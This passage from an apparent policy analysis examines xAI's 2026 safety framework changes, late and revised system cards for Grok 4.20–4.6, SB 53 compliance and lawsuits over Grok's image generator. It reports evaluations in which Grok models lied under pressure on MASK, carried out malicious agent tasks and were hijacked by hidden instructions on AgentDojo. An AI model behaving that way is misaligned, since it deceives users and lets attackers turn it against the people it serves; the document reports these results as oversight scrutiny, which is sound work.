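The December version kept both numerical limits from the August 2025 framework, and xAI again planned to add more. Six months later it had removed both. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June, contains no numerical limit anywhere. The main differences are these:

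| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry queries | Model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | No limit |
| Dishonesty | Model must lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK | No limit |
| Risks covered | Malicious use and loss of control | The four risks in the EU code |
| Tests named | Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP, BioLP-bench, Cybench, MASK | None |
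| Weapons development | Five stages at which xAI restricts help | "Critical steps", without a list |
| Cyberattacks | Ordinary refusals | Refusals, filters and monitoring |
| Condition for release | The two limits, though benefits may outweigh a bad result | Every systemic risk "determined to be acceptable" |
| Full risk assessment | No fixed interval | At least once a year |
| Reports by staff | Anonymous, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation", with no mention of protection |

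The new version is better in some respects. xAI wrote that it "will only proceed" with a model if the risks are acceptable, a commitment to hold back dangerous models that was missing from the February 2025 draft. It also removed two exceptions, one for releases whose benefits outweigh a bad test result and one that let its models answer dangerous requests if the information was easy to find online. In December, xAI had relied on its models being worse than human professionals at cyberattacks, but by June it accepted that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help.

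But xAI doesn't say what makes a risk acceptable. It refers to "risk tiers", "acceptance criteria" and a "margin of security" without defining them. The tiers may exist in a fuller version for the AI Office, since the EU code calls for measurable ones. Without them, outsiders can't check whether xAI keeps its promise not to release a dangerous model. In August 2025, AI Lab Watch needed only the framework and a card to show that Grok Code Fast 1 had broken a limit, which nobody could do with the June version of the framework.

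It is unclear whether this satisfies SB 53. The law requires a developer to describe how it approaches thresholds, but may not require it to publish a number. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's method as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while government bodies check their claims. It lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. xAI also gives no reason in the June document for removing the limits, although the law requires developers to justify material changes. xAI may have published a justification separately.

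The timing suggests that xAI rewrote the framework mainly for European regulators. The June version took effect a month before the Commission's new powers did, and much of the framework's structure and vocabulary comes from the code. That would explain the added procedures, but xAI had no reason under the code to delete limits it already had.

### When the cards of 2026 came out

xAI, by then owned by SpaceX, used the name SpaceXAI on its cards from July 2026 and became SpaceXSI in October, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu reports.

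| Model | Released in 2026 | Date of card | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | By 10 March | 7 April | At least 28 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 14 July | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 12 August | 0 |

The date for Grok 4.20 is 10 March, when developers got access, according to AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*. This is not a strong source, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) confirms that the model was already public when the company wrote the card. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) gives the launch date for Grok 4.5, and Park (2026) complained in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that the model had come without any card. The date for Grok 4.6 is when the company placed the model on the EU market, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

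*Introducing Grok 4.7*, from Cursor, the coding company that helped train these models, mentions a later official card with safeguard evaluations, but does not show whether the card was ready at launch.

xAI does not reliably publish its cards on time, though the delays shrank during 2026. Both late cards appear to have missed the deadline in SB 53, unless xAI had published the required information elsewhere. xAI was more punctual before the law applied. Between August and November 2025, it published cards for Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and its coding model no later than the day each was released.

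R1 doesn't easily explain this, because it was more than a year old when Grok 4.20 came out. Neither does inexperience, because xAI had already published on time. A race with OpenAI may have played a part in July, since Grok 4.5 opened to the public on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Park. Punctual cards also followed the criticism of Grok 4 and of Grok 4.5, so xAI may publish promptly when people are complaining and late when they are not. With so few releases, that pattern could be a coincidence.

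### What the cards reported

The three cards contain far more than xAI ever published about Grok 3. The table gives some of the results, but only the first two rows are reasonably comparable across all three models because xAI changed several of the tests between cards.

| Result | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, score | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, score | 91% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
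| Harmful requests answered | 0% | 1.1% | 0.93% |
| Harmful requests answered after a jailbreak | 1% | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Dangerous biology queries refused | No figure | 97.9% | 100% |
| Dishonesty under pressure | 27% (MASK) | 0.67% (revised scoring) | 1.90% (revised scoring) |

Grok 4.20 is the only one of these models that xAI released under the December framework, so readers should have been able to check it against both limits. It was well within the limit on dishonesty. For the limit on restricted queries, xAI gave no figure and wrote only that its filter "refuses almost all direct requests". The model probably met that limit too, but readers cannot confirm it.

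The worst results in this card concern agents. Grok 4.20 carried out 30% of the malicious tasks on AgentHarm, compared with 14% for Grok 4. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, attackers succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 2% for Grok 4. xAI reported neither test for Grok 4.5 or 4.6, though it promoted both models largely as agents, so readers can't tell whether these problems got better. It did add other tests, including one in which Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of harmful or borderline hacking requests.

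The card also contains a mistake that makes the model look less capable than it was. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than people at planning difficult genetic cloning, but the card's table shows that the model scored 67% and people scored 60%. The sentence would have been true of Grok 4, so xAI may have copied it from an earlier card.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) came out two weeks after the June framework took effect. It describes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" but gives no threshold. It now treats dishonesty as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", which is consistent with the removal of the limit on dishonesty.

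The very low dishonesty rate is partly due to the new scoring. xAI no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is defensible, because an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying. But many MASK questions give the model a role, so the change could remove a large share of the lies without making the model any more honest. The drop from 27% to below 1% therefore shows little about how much Grok improved.

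The company revised this card after six days. It had originally said that the model took the WMDP tests with safeguards on. SpaceXAI's revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) says that the biology and chemistry tests ran without safeguards unless otherwise noted, but the scores are unchanged. The difference matters because a score of 90.9% with safeguards on would mean that the safeguards blocked almost none of the hazardous questions.

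**Grok 4.6** has the longest card, at 41 pages, about eleven of which concern safety. SpaceXAI wrote that the model "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds" (FAIF is its Frontier AI Framework) on dangerous biology and chemistry. It cited the framework's June version as the document that defines those thresholds, but that version defines none. Under SB 53, a developer may not make misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. The company could defend the statement if it has thresholds in an internal document.

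Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the average for expert virologists and more than four times the example limit in the February 2025 draft. Any threshold that Grok 4.6 falls below must therefore be very high or be based on something other than this test. The score doesn't prove that the model could help a novice make a weapon, and its perfect refusal scores count in its favour.

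Five days after releasing Grok 4.6, xAI revised the model's card and listed what it had changed, including the results for dishonesty, self-harm and hacking, but it did not list the old figures. It still handled corrections better than in August 2025, when it removed the UK AI Security Institute's name from the Grok 4 card without telling readers.

Outside testing remains difficult to judge. xAI gave unnamed evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20, partly to look for deceptive behaviour. It named no outside safety tester for Grok 4.5. For Grok 4.6, unnamed evaluators confirmed the cyber results, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI, ran the test of radiological and nuclear requests. This is more outside testing than xAI arranged for Grok 3.

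### Complaints under SB 53

The Midas Project has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, but there appears to be no similar public complaint against xAI. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned safeguards for a coding model. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread its framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). In September, the watchdog said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

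Both accusations depended on specific commitments in OpenAI's framework. xAI's June framework contains very few, so the accusations don't show that xAI complies better. A law that makes companies follow their own policies gives them a reason to write vague ones. This may explain why xAI removed its limits, although there is no direct evidence of its motive.

### The disclosure law xAI challenged

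xAI has been less willing to accept another California law, AB 2013, under which developers must publish summaries of their training data. It sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. A federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI. The company asked an appeals court to reverse that decision on 18 November 2026, and the court had not ruled ten days later (Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

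xAI published a short data disclosure at the end of its December framework. According to the disclosure, xAI began training Grok 3 in about September 2024, four months before R1 appeared, and began training Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast the same month. The February 2025 draft applied only to models not yet in development, so on these dates it would have exempted every major model xAI released before Grok 4.1 in November 2025.

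xAI could reply that these are the dates on which it started the underlying base models. It gives Grok 1 and Grok 1.5 the same starting date too, which supports this reading. Even so, the exemption was potentially much wider than anyone could have known in February 2025.

### Safety staff and the engineer's lawsuit

xAI's documents reveal little about how many people do the work behind them. The company says on its safety page that it "actively" hires safety researchers, but gives no number. Some months after xAI's reported recruitment push in early 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The longer cards suggest that more people now run tests, although a small staff can also produce many benchmark results with automated tools.

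In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, former engineer Devin Kim claims that xAI fired him in 2025 for complaining about safety. The claim is still untested. If it is true, it bears on xAI's safety documentation, because the reliability of a system card depends on the testing behind it and on how candid staff can be internally. In its August 2025 framework, published a month before Kim lost his job, xAI had promised that staff could report breaches anonymously.

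SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but that protection began after Kim's dismissal. xAI removed its own promise of protection from the June framework. Because of the law, that change may have little legal effect, but the timing is odd, since a former employee sued over retaliation the same month.

### The states' lawsuits over sexualised images

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX over Grok's image generator, which xAI had released on X in December 2025. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) describes the allegations. Virginia claims that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, promoted a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, and falsely told consumers that they were protected from abuse. Oregon's attorney general called the missing safeguards "a feature, not a bug". Both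 states want damages and better safeguards. Virginia is asking for $2,500 per wilful violation, so 400 proven violations would cost $1 million, the maximum penalty for one breach of SB 53.

SpaceXSI condemned sexual material involving children, including AI-generated material, and said that X and Grok were no place for it or for non-consensual explicit images of real people. It said people who try to make such material should be prosecuted. In the reply as Barmann quotes it, the company does not address whether it had removed safeguards.

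These suits mainly concern harms that system cards for language models do not cover. Grok 4.20 could use a separate image generator, Grok Imagine, but xAI's card for the model contains no test of the resulting images. xAI added a child-safety test to the Grok 4.5 card and reported that the model complied with none of the prompts, but that result does not apply to Grok Imagine either. SB 53 would not have required xAI to test for sexualised images, because they are not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

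Virginia's claim about false assurances is the most relevant to safety documentation. If the state proves it, readers will have reason to be more sceptical of what xAI writes about its other safeguards. A third state, New Mexico, sued Musk personally along with xAI, X and SpaceX, and alleges that they ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026)). If proven, this would lend some support to Kim's account, since both are about how the company treated employees who raised concerns.
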